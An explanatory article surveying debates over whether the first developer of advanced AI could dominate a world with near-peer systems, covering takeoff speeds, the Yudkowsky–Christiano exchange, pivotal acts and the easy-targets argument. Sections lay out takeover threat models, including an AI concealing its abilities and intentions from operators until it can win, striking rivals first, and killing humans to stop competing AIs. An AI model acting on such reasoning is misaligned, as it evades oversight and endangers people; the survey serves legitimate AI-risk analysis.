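# Could the first developer of advanced AI dominate a world that already has AI systems nearly as strong?

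## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and what near-peer systems change

Researchers have long asked whether the first developer of very powerful AI could turn its lead into lasting control of the world. "Very powerful" usually means either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, or superintelligence, which does nearly all such work far better than the best humans. Early discussions tended to focus on a single project with such a system in a world that had nothing like it. The question is harder to answer when rivals and the wider economy already use AI that is only slightly weaker.

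Suppose a company's newest system could overpower the world of two years ago. It could break into most of that world's computer networks, out-plan their defenders and design weapons they could not counter. But the company's closest rival is only four months behind, and banks, armies and software firms have spent those two years buying AI and using some of it to repair the weaknesses the new system would have exploited. The rival's AI is a near-peer system, meaning one in someone else's hands that trails the leader's by months rather than years. It is therefore much less clear that the company could overpower the world as it is now.

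### Having the advantage and using it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, adopt his definition. They argue that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race, and that a decisive advantage would be the finish line for AI. If AI never gives anyone such an advantage, a country that comes second loses something, but the winner cannot dominate it and it may catch up in time. They doubt that coming first would bring complete domination.

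Whether an advantage is decisive depends on how capable the rest of the world is. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The company in the example faces the same problem, with a gap of two years instead of a thousand. According to the entry, dominating the world is also much harder than destroying it, because domination may require being safe from every present and future attack.

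Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter definition: the ability to get one's preferred outcome across all levers of power, and to keep that position indefinitely. They think it far from clear that AI could give any country such an advantage, partly because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear. Suppose the company in the four-month case could conquer the world today but not once its rival draws level. It would have a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition, but would meet the stricter one only if it could use the four months to make its position permanent.

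Neither definition implies that the holder will use its advantage. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that a faction able to take over the world might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. Patell and Guest base a policy on the difference between having the advantage and using it. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. This is difficult partly because an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had the advantage.

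An AI might be less inclined than a government to hold back from using a decisive strategic advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that restrain humans do not apply to artificial systems. One such factor is aversion to risk, since few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Near-peer rivals also make restraint riskier for any holder, human or not. With a lead of four months rather than decades, a holder that waits may lose the advantage for good.

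If the holder of a decisive strategic advantage used it successfully, the result could be what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The term covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules, and even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton can therefore arise by agreement, without anyone holding a decisive strategic advantage, and an advantage that nobody uses does not produce one. An agency with a decisive technological lead could create a singleton by using that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom thinks that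 a singleton of some kind will more likely than not form eventually, and that it might then be permanently stable.

An AI system could do a great deal of harm without dominating the world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposes a weaker notion, the major strategic advantage, which is enough of an edge, in technology or anything else, to put human society at risk of a catastrophe. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more. That number is a convention, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set theirs at 100 million deaths. The concept is useful here because near-peer systems can make such harm more likely even while they prevent any one system from dominating.

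Competition between AI systems rewards early action. Suppose two systems could each eventually take over if they prepared for long enough. One estimates that it has a 20% chance of success if it moves now and a 50% chance if it prepares for another year undisturbed. It also estimates a 70% chance that the other system will strike first during that year. Waiting therefore gives it only a 15% chance of success (30% of 50%), so it does better to move now, although it will probably fail. Sotala adds that an AI may break with its developers without seeking a takeover, for example to gain enough independence to resist a stronger AI. In a world with several such systems, hundreds of millions of people could die without anyone ending up in control of the world.

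### Fast and slow takeoff

How strong other developers' AI systems are when the strongest one arrives depends on how takeoff unfolds. AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as AI's transition from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

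Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined slow and fast takeoff differently in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which he and Yudkowsky debated passage by passage in 2021. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a slow takeoff therefore includes some years of growth about six times as fast as 3%, before growth speeds up further. In a fast takeoff, as Christiano describes it, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, and whoever builds AGI has a decisive strategic advantage.

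Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of fast takeoff, did not recognise his view in that description. He expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone, with no stretch of 3,000% growth. In both versions of fast takeoff, weaker systems have changed little before the overwhelming one appears, and this is what matters for dominance. In a slow takeoff, slightly weaker systems have already transformed the world by the time the strongest one arrives. Christiano expects this because he thinks a somewhat worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and nearly as useful.

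A takeoff that is "slow" in this sense need not last many years. One that lasted three years would be moderate on Bostrom's timescale and could easily be slow by Christiano's test. The LessWrong contributor Raemon objects to the term for this reason in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), and would prefer "smooth" and "sharp". Raemon tentatively expects smooth takeoffs to be quicker on average, because developers would apply AI to AI research throughout, not only near the end. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the same mechanism. Early AI systems speed up research a little and later ones do most of it, so the last stages of even a gradual process may take very little time. Yudkowsky instead draws the slow curve as starting to rise a little earlier and reaching its top later, but even then the label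 alone does not show how much time anyone has.

Christiano's test also has a weakness. It measures total output, and AI could progress gradually without moving that total until very late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, shows this by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI-driven part starts at 0.01% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest stands still. Total output then grows by about 0.1% in the first year, 1% in the second, 9% in the third and 82% in the fourth. Output first completes a four-year doubling at the end of year four, but by then the first one-year doubling has already begun. This world therefore fails the test for slow takeoff, even though its AI sector grew at a constant rate.

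The growth figures are therefore only a proxy for whether one developer could dominate. That depends on whether other people's AI can defend networks, run factories and fight, and some of that could happen with little effect on world output. A slow takeoff also doesn't guarantee near-peers. One developer could build every intermediate system itself, rent them all out, and stay years ahead of any competitor while the economy changed.

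The two pictures also call for different preparations. In a fast takeoff, a single actor controls the whole process and, if it is wise, can do everything right without having to persuade a government. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, argues that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should focus on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more on being able to steer government and corporate policy.

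### Two ways to measure a lead

"Four months behind" is a statement about time. It gives the leader's clock-time lead, which is how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands today. The capability lead is how much more the leader's system can do at one moment than the follower's. How much capability four months is worth depends on the speed of progress:

- If capability doubles every twelve months, a four-month lead makes the leader's system about 1.26 times as capable as the follower's.
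- If capability doubles every month, the same four months make it 16 times as capable.

Kokotajlo's review illustrates a lead in time with two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. Kokotajlo wrote the review to retract part of an earlier argument. He says he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas that the leader keeps to itself.

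The distinction matters because someone who expects the leader to win can describe its lead as a factor of 16, while someone who doubts it can describe the same lead as four months. Neither number measures power, because there is no agreed way to convert "16 times as capable" into the odds of winning a war. Even a small capability lead could be enough if it were in the one skill that decided the conflict.

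### Who would hold the advantage

The discussion so far has assumed that a company holds the advantage, but the holder could also be a state, a small group inside either, or the AI itself. Who holds it affects how plausible a decisive strategic advantage is. Christiano, whom Kokotajlo quotes, accepts that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that accelerating progress would shorten the time this takes. He doubts that a smaller entity such as a corporation could do it. Kokotajlo replies that small entities often gain control of large ones. He has in mind a corporation that takes over the United States government from within rather than fighting it.

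There may be little separation between company and state in any case. In the United States, companies have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI, as Patell and Guest observe, but the government can buy what they make. It has already awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses. Foreign governments may also see a company and its home government as a single actor. After DeepMind, which Google owns, built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked its abilities to American state power.

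The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could be smaller than a state or a company. Bostrom mentions an elite group or a single individual with a decisive technological advantage. The people who own the system also may not control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by whether developers are expected to keep control. Adherents of what it calls the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power and keep its system under control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but expect humanity to lose control of it. The advantage would then belong to a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the company that built it would have gained nothing from its lead over its rival.

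### Three positions

The dominance doctrine is the current form of the view that the leader will pull far ahead. It holds that once AI systems do the work of AI research, progress will accelerate so steeply (an intelligence explosion) that even a small head start will grow until nobody can catch up. The opposing view is that weaker systems will already have taken the easy targets, such as unpatched software and unserved markets, so the leader will face capable rivals. In the version that Kokotajlo (2019) disputes in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, these rivals will form coalitions to counterbalance the leader. Kokotajlo argues that gradual progress can still end in one actor's dominance, because when everything moves faster, a lead of months may be worth what a lead of decades used to be.

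People who hold these views disagree about how long a lead lasts once AI does much of the research, and about whether weaker systems use up the opportunities or leave some that only a stronger system can take. They disagree about how large a lead a developer would need to dominate, especially against a rival with nuclear weapons, and about what rivals would do in the months when they could see this coming. They also disagree about whether a leader would need to defeat its rivals or could bypass them through markets and governments.

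The answers also matter to a developer that doesn't want to rule anyone. Its four-month lead is the time it can spend on caution before its rival catches up, so the lead limits how long it can delay and how long it can restrict its system to a few chosen uses.

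## The case that the first developer pulls clear of everyone else

The case rests on an expected intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimisation power") divided by the difficulty of making further gains ("recalcitrance"). While humans do the research, the effort grows slowly, because it takes decades to raise and train a researcher. Once the system does most of the work, every gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. Improvement then accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as quickly.

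The effect on rivals depends on how far the follower is behind the leader and how long the leader takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Suppose the follower is four months behind. If the transition takes two weeks, the leader has a superintelligence about three and a half months before the follower reaches roughly human ability. If it takes three years, both projects are in transition for most of that time. Bostrom therefore expects a fast takeoff to give one project a decisive strategic advantage, and a slow one to leave several projects in competition.

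In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of their debate over *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect a short transition. He accepts that a slightly worse AI will always exist before an overwhelming one, but denies that the weaker AI will affect the world nearly as much, because a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact.

### Feedback with a critical point

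Christiano's essay argues that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answers with a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits it releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new splits that each split causes. Take two piles of uranium, one with a factor of 0.999 and the other with a factor of 1.001, and start each with 1,000 splitting atoms:

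| Rounds | Splits per round at 0.999 | Splits per round at 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | about 370 | about 2,700 |
| 10,000 | almost none | about 22 million |

The factors differ by 0.2%, but one reaction dies out and the other explodes. In AI, the corresponding number would be how many further improvements each improvement allows the system to find. Self-improvement peters out if that number is below one and feeds itself if it is above one. Yudkowsky points out that an almost critical pile did exist before the first critical one, but only an hour before. He thinks the gap between mediocre and great self-improvement might be a month, or an hour.

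In an exchange, Yudkowsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn describe the same idea as a slide that ends at an edge. Yudkowsky adds that methods that improve easily with more computing power will tend to produce the first interesting results. Those are also the methods that a developer could most easily push over the edge by adding computers.

Christiano replies that AI will improve AI by doing the same research and development that people do now, and will get better at it gradually. He argues that AI could overtake human researchers as soon as it is about as fast as they are, before it can double its own ability in ten seconds. In his account, AI first doubles the speed of the whole field, then perhaps doubles it again after six months, and again after another three. If some system could go from modest to overwhelming ability in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month and would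 have taken off first.

The arithmetic of the chain reaction partly supports him. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction takes 693 rounds to double. A round lasts a small fraction of a second in a pile of uranium, but if a round of AI improvement took a day, doubling would take almost two years. Crossing the threshold means that growth will continue, but it doesn't determine how fast.

People also keep supplying new ideas, as an outside source can keep feeding neutrons into a nuclear pile. With a steady supply, a factor of 0.5 doubles the total output, 0.9 multiplies it by ten and 0.99 by a hundred. AI would therefore multiply the output of human researchers many times over before it could sustain progress without them.

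Neither calculation can determine how long AI systems would take to approach the threshold. If one training run took a system from 0.9 to above one, nobody would have time to use the systems in between. Christiano thinks the speed of AI progress can be measured, for example by how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls. Yudkowsky doubts that such a measure would track anything important. The threshold argument is therefore hard to test in advance, which is a weakness in a forecast meant to guide policy.

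### An AI that waits until it can hide

A small gain in ability could also cause a large change in behaviour. Yudkowsky expects that an AI able to conceal only 95% of what its actions mean would avoid any suspicious action, because its operators might catch it. It could take such actions once it was confident of concealing everything.

Suppose a takeover needs 50 separate steps and the operators will stop it if they notice even one. An AI with a 95% chance of hiding each step would succeed about 8% of the time. With a 99.9% chance per step, it would succeed about 95% of the time. An improvement of less than five percentage points per step would therefore change the takeover from likely to fail to likely to succeed.

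If an AI waited to act until it was strong enough to win, progress would look slower than it is. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so its best plan is to wait a year and seem less intelligent than it is. Operators may also hide what their AI can do. If it could design nanotechnology that was not quite good enough to protect the world, revealing this would attract unwelcome attention for little gain.

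Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers constantly train AI systems to do things that look impressive, which selects against any system that holds back. By the time an AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, he argued, other systems will have done things only slightly less impressive.

Christiano's reply is stronger for an AI's abilities than for its intentions. An AI could do excellent research in full view while waiting for a chance to turn on its developers. Rivals would then have strong AI of their own, which counts against the leader pulling clear, but nobody would have been warned of the AI's intentions. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. He disagrees about what the world would look like just before the coup.

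Competition between AI systems rewards early action, which also weakens the argument for waiting. Some systems might act before they were able to hide, and their failure would alert everyone else.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main historical example is the human species. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10% of the impact. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed little, while the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons.

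Yudkowsky attributes the difference to generality. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains could also build nuclear power plants. Since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must have made humans capable in many fields at once. An AI developer might come across a similar change. Its system would then go from useful in some areas to better than humans in nearly all areas, while a rival's system without the change stayed at its earlier level.

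Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction in their surroundings, not for usefulness. Their ability to design technology or do science barely affected whether they survived or reproduced, so evolution had not yet selected for it, and a small change could improve it hugely. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so they should find such improvements early and in small steps.

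The blog article compares the chimpanzee to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from nearly zero to millions overnight. Sales can jump that much only because the company ignored an obvious way to make money for years, and AI companies are unlikely to be so careless.

Yudkowsky answers that the human case is still evidence about what is possible. He argues that some small change to a mind's design can add a great deal of general ability, whether or not anyone is looking for it. He finds it "very plausibly true" that engineers will reach general intelligence at a more primitive stage than evolution did, as Christiano expects. But he argues that a developer that saw such a result could give the system a hundred times more computing power, and might not need years to turn it into something dangerous.

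Christiano's reply lowers the probability of a late jump without ruling it out. The comparison between chimpanzees and humans shows that a small design change can have enormous effects, but not that a whole industry would miss such a change for years before a single developer found it. The timing is also uncertain. The seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and modern humans are a small part of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The article scales this to the history of AI since 1955 and gets about one year between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI, though it calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced".

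Yudkowsky also asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. These examples are weaker evidence for a jump in ability, because customers and investors tend to gather around one seller or one currency. They do support the related point that a small advantage can bring most of the rewards where the market favours a single winner.

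### Slow adoption of weaker systems

Even if useful AI arrives years before overwhelming AI, laws and habits may stop it from changing much. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines, which scientists can already design in a day. Most of the remaining time goes on getting permission to sell them, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. A perfect translation program would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. An AI that can drive cars might exist for some years before regulators allow it on the roads, and the world could end during those years.

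He thinks the economy rewards cleverness only when it is great enough to get around the rules altogether. Digital money that was 10% better than earlier attempts would have been illegal, but Bitcoin spread before regulators could stop it. An overwhelmingly powerful AI would be an extreme case, since it would not need anyone's approval to build what it wanted. He therefore expects ordinary economic growth until such an AI arrives.

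Christiano replies that AI could improve many parts of the economy without waiting for a medical regulator, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, chips and everything else that goes into a data centre. Some governments might refuse to allow it, but he thinks it unlikely that all of them would. He also expects the delay in adopting AI to shrink gradually, because people are slow to adopt today's AI and will be quick to adopt very powerful AI, so systems in between should take an intermediate time.

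Yudkowsky's argument about slow sectors is most convincing for medicine, housing and transport. It is much less convincing for computer security and AI research, where a firm can often start using a new tool without anyone's permission. These two sectors matter for dominance because they would determine whether a leader could break into its rivals' networks or outpace their research.

Christiano accepts one case in which delay would produce a sudden takeoff. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then one day changed their minds, the delayed progress could arrive all at once. A rule that slowed every developer could have this effect, and so could a single cautious developer that kept a powerful research system switched off until it felt forced to use it.

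### Why one developer might cross the threshold alone

A threshold would not by itself produce a single winner, because two developers could cross it in the same week. Yudkowsky also argues that important advances often happen away from where most of the money is going. The Wright brothers' aircraft accounted for a tiny part of transport spending. Many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built its Go program, but no other medium-sized team with similar computing resources was trying to build a system like it. Similarly, somebody might spend $1 billion on the path that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. He expects the decisive system to be a research prototype well ahead of anything on sale.

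Christiano replies that investment in AI will have grown so large that no promising path is left unexplored. He thinks progress in Go jumped because a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the pace, and that this cannot happen again in a crowded industry. In his 2022 essay he also criticises Yudkowsky for long expecting real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Yudkowsky thinks a crowded race is possible but not the default. Even then, he notes, one company can keep an advantage that its competitors fail to copy, as the chipmaker TSMC has done.

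If the first AI to cross the threshold were misaligned, it would have a strong reason to stop a second from following. In his exchange with Tallinn, Yudkowsky argues that killing all humans would be the obvious way for it to prevent them from building another AGI that could cause it real trouble. A follower four months behind would then be a target, and being that close would help it little if the first system could act within days.

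### The pivotal act

People who expect this outcome have proposed that a careful developer who got there first with an AI it controlled could perform a pivotal act, a single large action that permanently stops anyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do so as well. He argues that it would not help for the leader to build only weak, harmless systems, because a competitor could still destroy the world six months later.

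His usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train AI. He uses it to indicate roughly how much power such an act would take, though he calls it a mild overestimate and does not recommend doing it. The act would also have to stop manufacturers from replacing the chips.

Yudkowsky believes there is no weak pivotal act, meaning one that would protect the world from every other developer but is simple enough for a safe, limited AI. If there were, people could probably do it already. They cannot, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. The developer would therefore need an AI that could do things its operators could not work out themselves, such as designing nanomachines that find and disable chips all over the world. An AI able to do that could also kill everyone, so he expects AI to become dangerous before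 it can perform a pivotal act. He would accept even an AGI that performed one with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Christiano rejects both the need for a single act and the order in which the two levels arrive. He expects AI to contribute to alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. By the time AI can double the speed of AI research, it should be able to speed up alignment research greatly too. It could also help demonstrate the danger to others and use up opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow. The total risk could fall a great deal without any one of these contributions being decisive.

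Gradual progress alone does not settle this dispute. Suppose ability rises smoothly from 0 to 100, AI becomes able to kill everyone at 60, and it becomes able to protect everyone at 70. Developers then have to pass through the dangerous range between 60 and 70, however slowly they go. If the two numbers are swapped, they can stop at 60 with AI that can protect everyone but cannot yet kill everyone. Christiano's list of useful tasks gives reasons to think that AI becomes helpful early, but Yudkowsky would reply that help with research does not stop a reckless competitor. Their underlying disagreement is about whether governments and other developers, given better evidence and better tools, would take the remaining steps needed to protect everyone.

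A pivotal act also requires, in effect, a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano argues that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict computers everywhere could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would be right to see it as an existential threat. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world covertly and how strongly governments would respond. A commenter on a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that every government would be the laboratory's enemy after such an act, so the laboratory would have to defeat their armies or win their consent, and would end up as something close to a world government.

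### The cost of planning one

Critch's own objection, in *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), concerns the years before the act. He considers a developer that plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force, whether through hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, media campaigns or threats. It must hire people who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with it. As it grows, staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If it gets a powerful system, it will be under pressure to use the system quickly, before competitors can defend themselves or shut the developer down.

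The plan would also give rivals reason to race harder and take more risks. Staff change jobs and take what they know with them, so other companies would learn that this one was prepared to invade their property. Critch accepts that humanity should have ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build and use them. Developers could instead show surprising capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

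Some readers were not persuaded by Critch's argument. One commenter pointed out that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though its risks are far easier to understand than those of AI. Readers on this side also argued that one developer acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than the major governments acting together, and that this outweighed the problems Critch described. Critch replied that they were judging the act in isolation, when the developer would have to hold the intention for years and live with the reactions to it.

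In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argued that many institutions could together bring about a large change. One of his examples is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters can shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that vague descriptions make them sound less frightening.

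Yudkowsky's questions apply to any scheme that can stop every dangerous project, including one run by many governments. But Critch's objection is particularly serious for a developer with near-peer rivals. A leader that expects overwhelming power within days of crossing a threshold may think it can ignore how others feel about it, but one that stays four months ahead for several years has to coexist with rivals who know what it intends and have capable AI of their own.

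### The view since 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restated the position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, humans will go extinct, whichever company or country builds it first. They still expect the first superintelligence to become far more powerful than everyone else, including its own developer.

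They propose an international halt to the development of superintelligence, with governments monitoring large collections of advanced chips. MIRI's policy researchers followed the book with a draft international agreement for such a halt. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had argued that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. The halt is meant to meet that condition and would achieve much of what a pivotal act was supposed to, but by agreement instead of force. It relies on the government cooperation that Yudkowsky had thought unlikely and that Christiano and Critch had preferred.

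## The case that weaker AI systems will already have taken the easy targets

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will exist before an overwhelming one. On the opposing view, the owners of the weaker AI may have spent months or years using it to win customers, find flaws in software and equip armies by the time the stronger system arrives. The stronger system's developer would then find that other people already hold or defend most of what an AI could easily win.

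### From one firm to a whole economy

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. The record of their debate includes a thought experiment about a company called UberTool, which plans to improve its own tools until its costs are so low that it can suddenly dominate most industries. An investor might back it on even a tiny chance of success, because the gains would be enormous. Hanson asks what would convince the investor that the company had even that chance. Yudkowsky answers that UberTool would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains or human brains.

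Hanson's question puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects one firm to get far ahead of the rest of the economy. UberTool's competitors would also be buying and building better tools, so UberTool would have to improve faster than all of them together.

Yudkowsky thinks later events went against Hanson. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says Hanson expected AI to advance separately in each field, and expected any breakthrough to have a forerunner almost as good. He counts DeepMind's Go program, the language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as refutations. He adds that progress between 2015 and 2020 was even further from Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's own predictions had been. But none of these breakthroughs let its developer dominate other industries, which is what UberTool planned to do.

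Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that progress will be gradual. He reasoned that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. His argument does not depend on Hanson's more detailed claims about how minds work, many of which he disagrees with.

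As historical support, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* cites a chart showing that British economic output rose smoothly through the Industrial Revolution. The chart is decent evidence about the speed of growth but weak evidence about dominance, because total output would look much the same whether a thousand firms shared the gains or one firm took them all.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano, who was then working at OpenAI, said that the easy computers would have "already been taken over by much dumber AIs" before human-level AI arrived. He thinks its first developer therefore could not do what some people imagine and send it out on the internet to take over every computer. He expects the leader to be one participant in a "soup" of very powerful systems, with no windfall to collect.

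In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he presents the same idea as a reason for hope. He compares unclaimed opportunities to free energy in physics, the energy in a system that is available to do work. A misaligned AI could use these opportunities to grow explosively, but well-behaved AI systems could use them up first. In the interview, the dumber AIs may belong to anyone, including criminals. If criminals have already taken over the computers that are easy to hack, the world is hard for a newcomer to conquer but still unsafe.

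### The investment argument

Christiano's 2018 essay also argues from investors' incentives. Suppose training an AGI capable of taking over the world costs $X. Six months earlier, he argues, somebody would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to spend $X/2 on a system that could transform the world but not take it over, because they would earn six months of "absurd profits". So by the time anyone can train the system that could take over, a weaker one should already have made somebody rich.

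The argument requires more than it seems to, because training also gets cheaper over the six months. If X is, for illustration, $20 billion, and the cost of training a system of a given ability halves every year, then the $10 billion the earlier developer spends in January buys what about $7 billion will buy in July. Its system is equivalent to one built on 35% of the later budget. The argument works if a system of that size can already transform the world, but not if most of the useful ability comes from the remaining 65%.

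The essay also gives a military version of the argument. If an AGI would give its developer a decisive strategic advantage, someone else could have spent less, earlier, to get a fairly large military advantage and used it to take the developer's possessions. The same reasoning applies to that earlier party and to each predecessor, back to advantages too small to threaten anyone. On this view, no advantage ever becomes decisive, because someone uses a smaller one first. The military version is weaker than the commercial one, which relies on investors taking a profit when they see one, as most will. Few governments with a large but not overwhelming lead will start a war merely because they would probably win.

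In response to the claim that someone could train a slightly worse AI first, Yudkowsky points out that evolution also produced *Homo erectus* before modern humans. He thinks the investment argument works only if there is no threshold at which AI begins to improve itself explosively. In his picture, an AI gains a decisive advantage through that self-improvement and nanotechnology, and the system from six months earlier had not achieved 95% of either.

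He doesn't deny that somebody may make money along the way. A company might profitably sell a superhuman translation program for six months without world output doubling and without any effect on what happens next. The investment argument therefore has a gap, because those profits protect people only if somebody spends them on better security or on AI that can resist the stronger system.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the owners of a transformative AI would use it fully. He thinks an AI that could transform the world quickly despite bureaucratic resistance would be dangerous enough to improve itself explosively if its owners ran it harder. Sensible owners would therefore hold back until they could do something that prevented the world from ending. If they held back, the months of absurd profits would never happen, and the targets would still be there when the next system arrived.

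Yudkowsky also objects that Christiano's picture leaves no room for secrets about AI, in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of things that people could find out but few have. He says it requires everyone to know which line of research leads to AGI and how much it will pay at each stage, and to act on that knowledge at once. He compares this to a world that had built its vaccine factories before Covid-19 appeared because somebody had predicted the profits.

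Christiano again answers that a crowded field leaves few paths unexplored, and he expects it to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI is this powerful. He would not be surprised if a project singled out for its success returned ten times its cost, but he would be surprised by a far greater return. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world went from having spent $100 billion on research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. A developer with that much new money could skip the stages at which others would have profited.

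### The argument in steps

Christiano never sets out the easy-targets argument formally, but it has four steps:

1. Weaker AI systems exist before the strongest one.
2. Their owners have reason to use them.
3. Whatever these systems are able to win, somebody either wins or defends.
4. The leader therefore meets richer and better-armed rivals, and mostly harder targets are left.

A specialised system could be much weaker than the leader's overall and still be superhuman at the one skill that a particular target requires, such as finding errors in computer code. Christiano points out in the interview that a program can play chess much better than a human while using far less computation than an insect's brain. He thinks it conceivable that an AI only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat humans at both.

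For the second step, Christiano relies mostly on competition. He says that most resources are unclaimed and that whoever develops technology faster gets more of them, so anyone who goes slowly while others hurry will lose out. Without competition, people would still want nicer things next year, and many would use AI as soon as it was practical, but he guesses that the AI safety problem would be about a third as large. This implies that much of the pressure to use up easy targets would disappear too.

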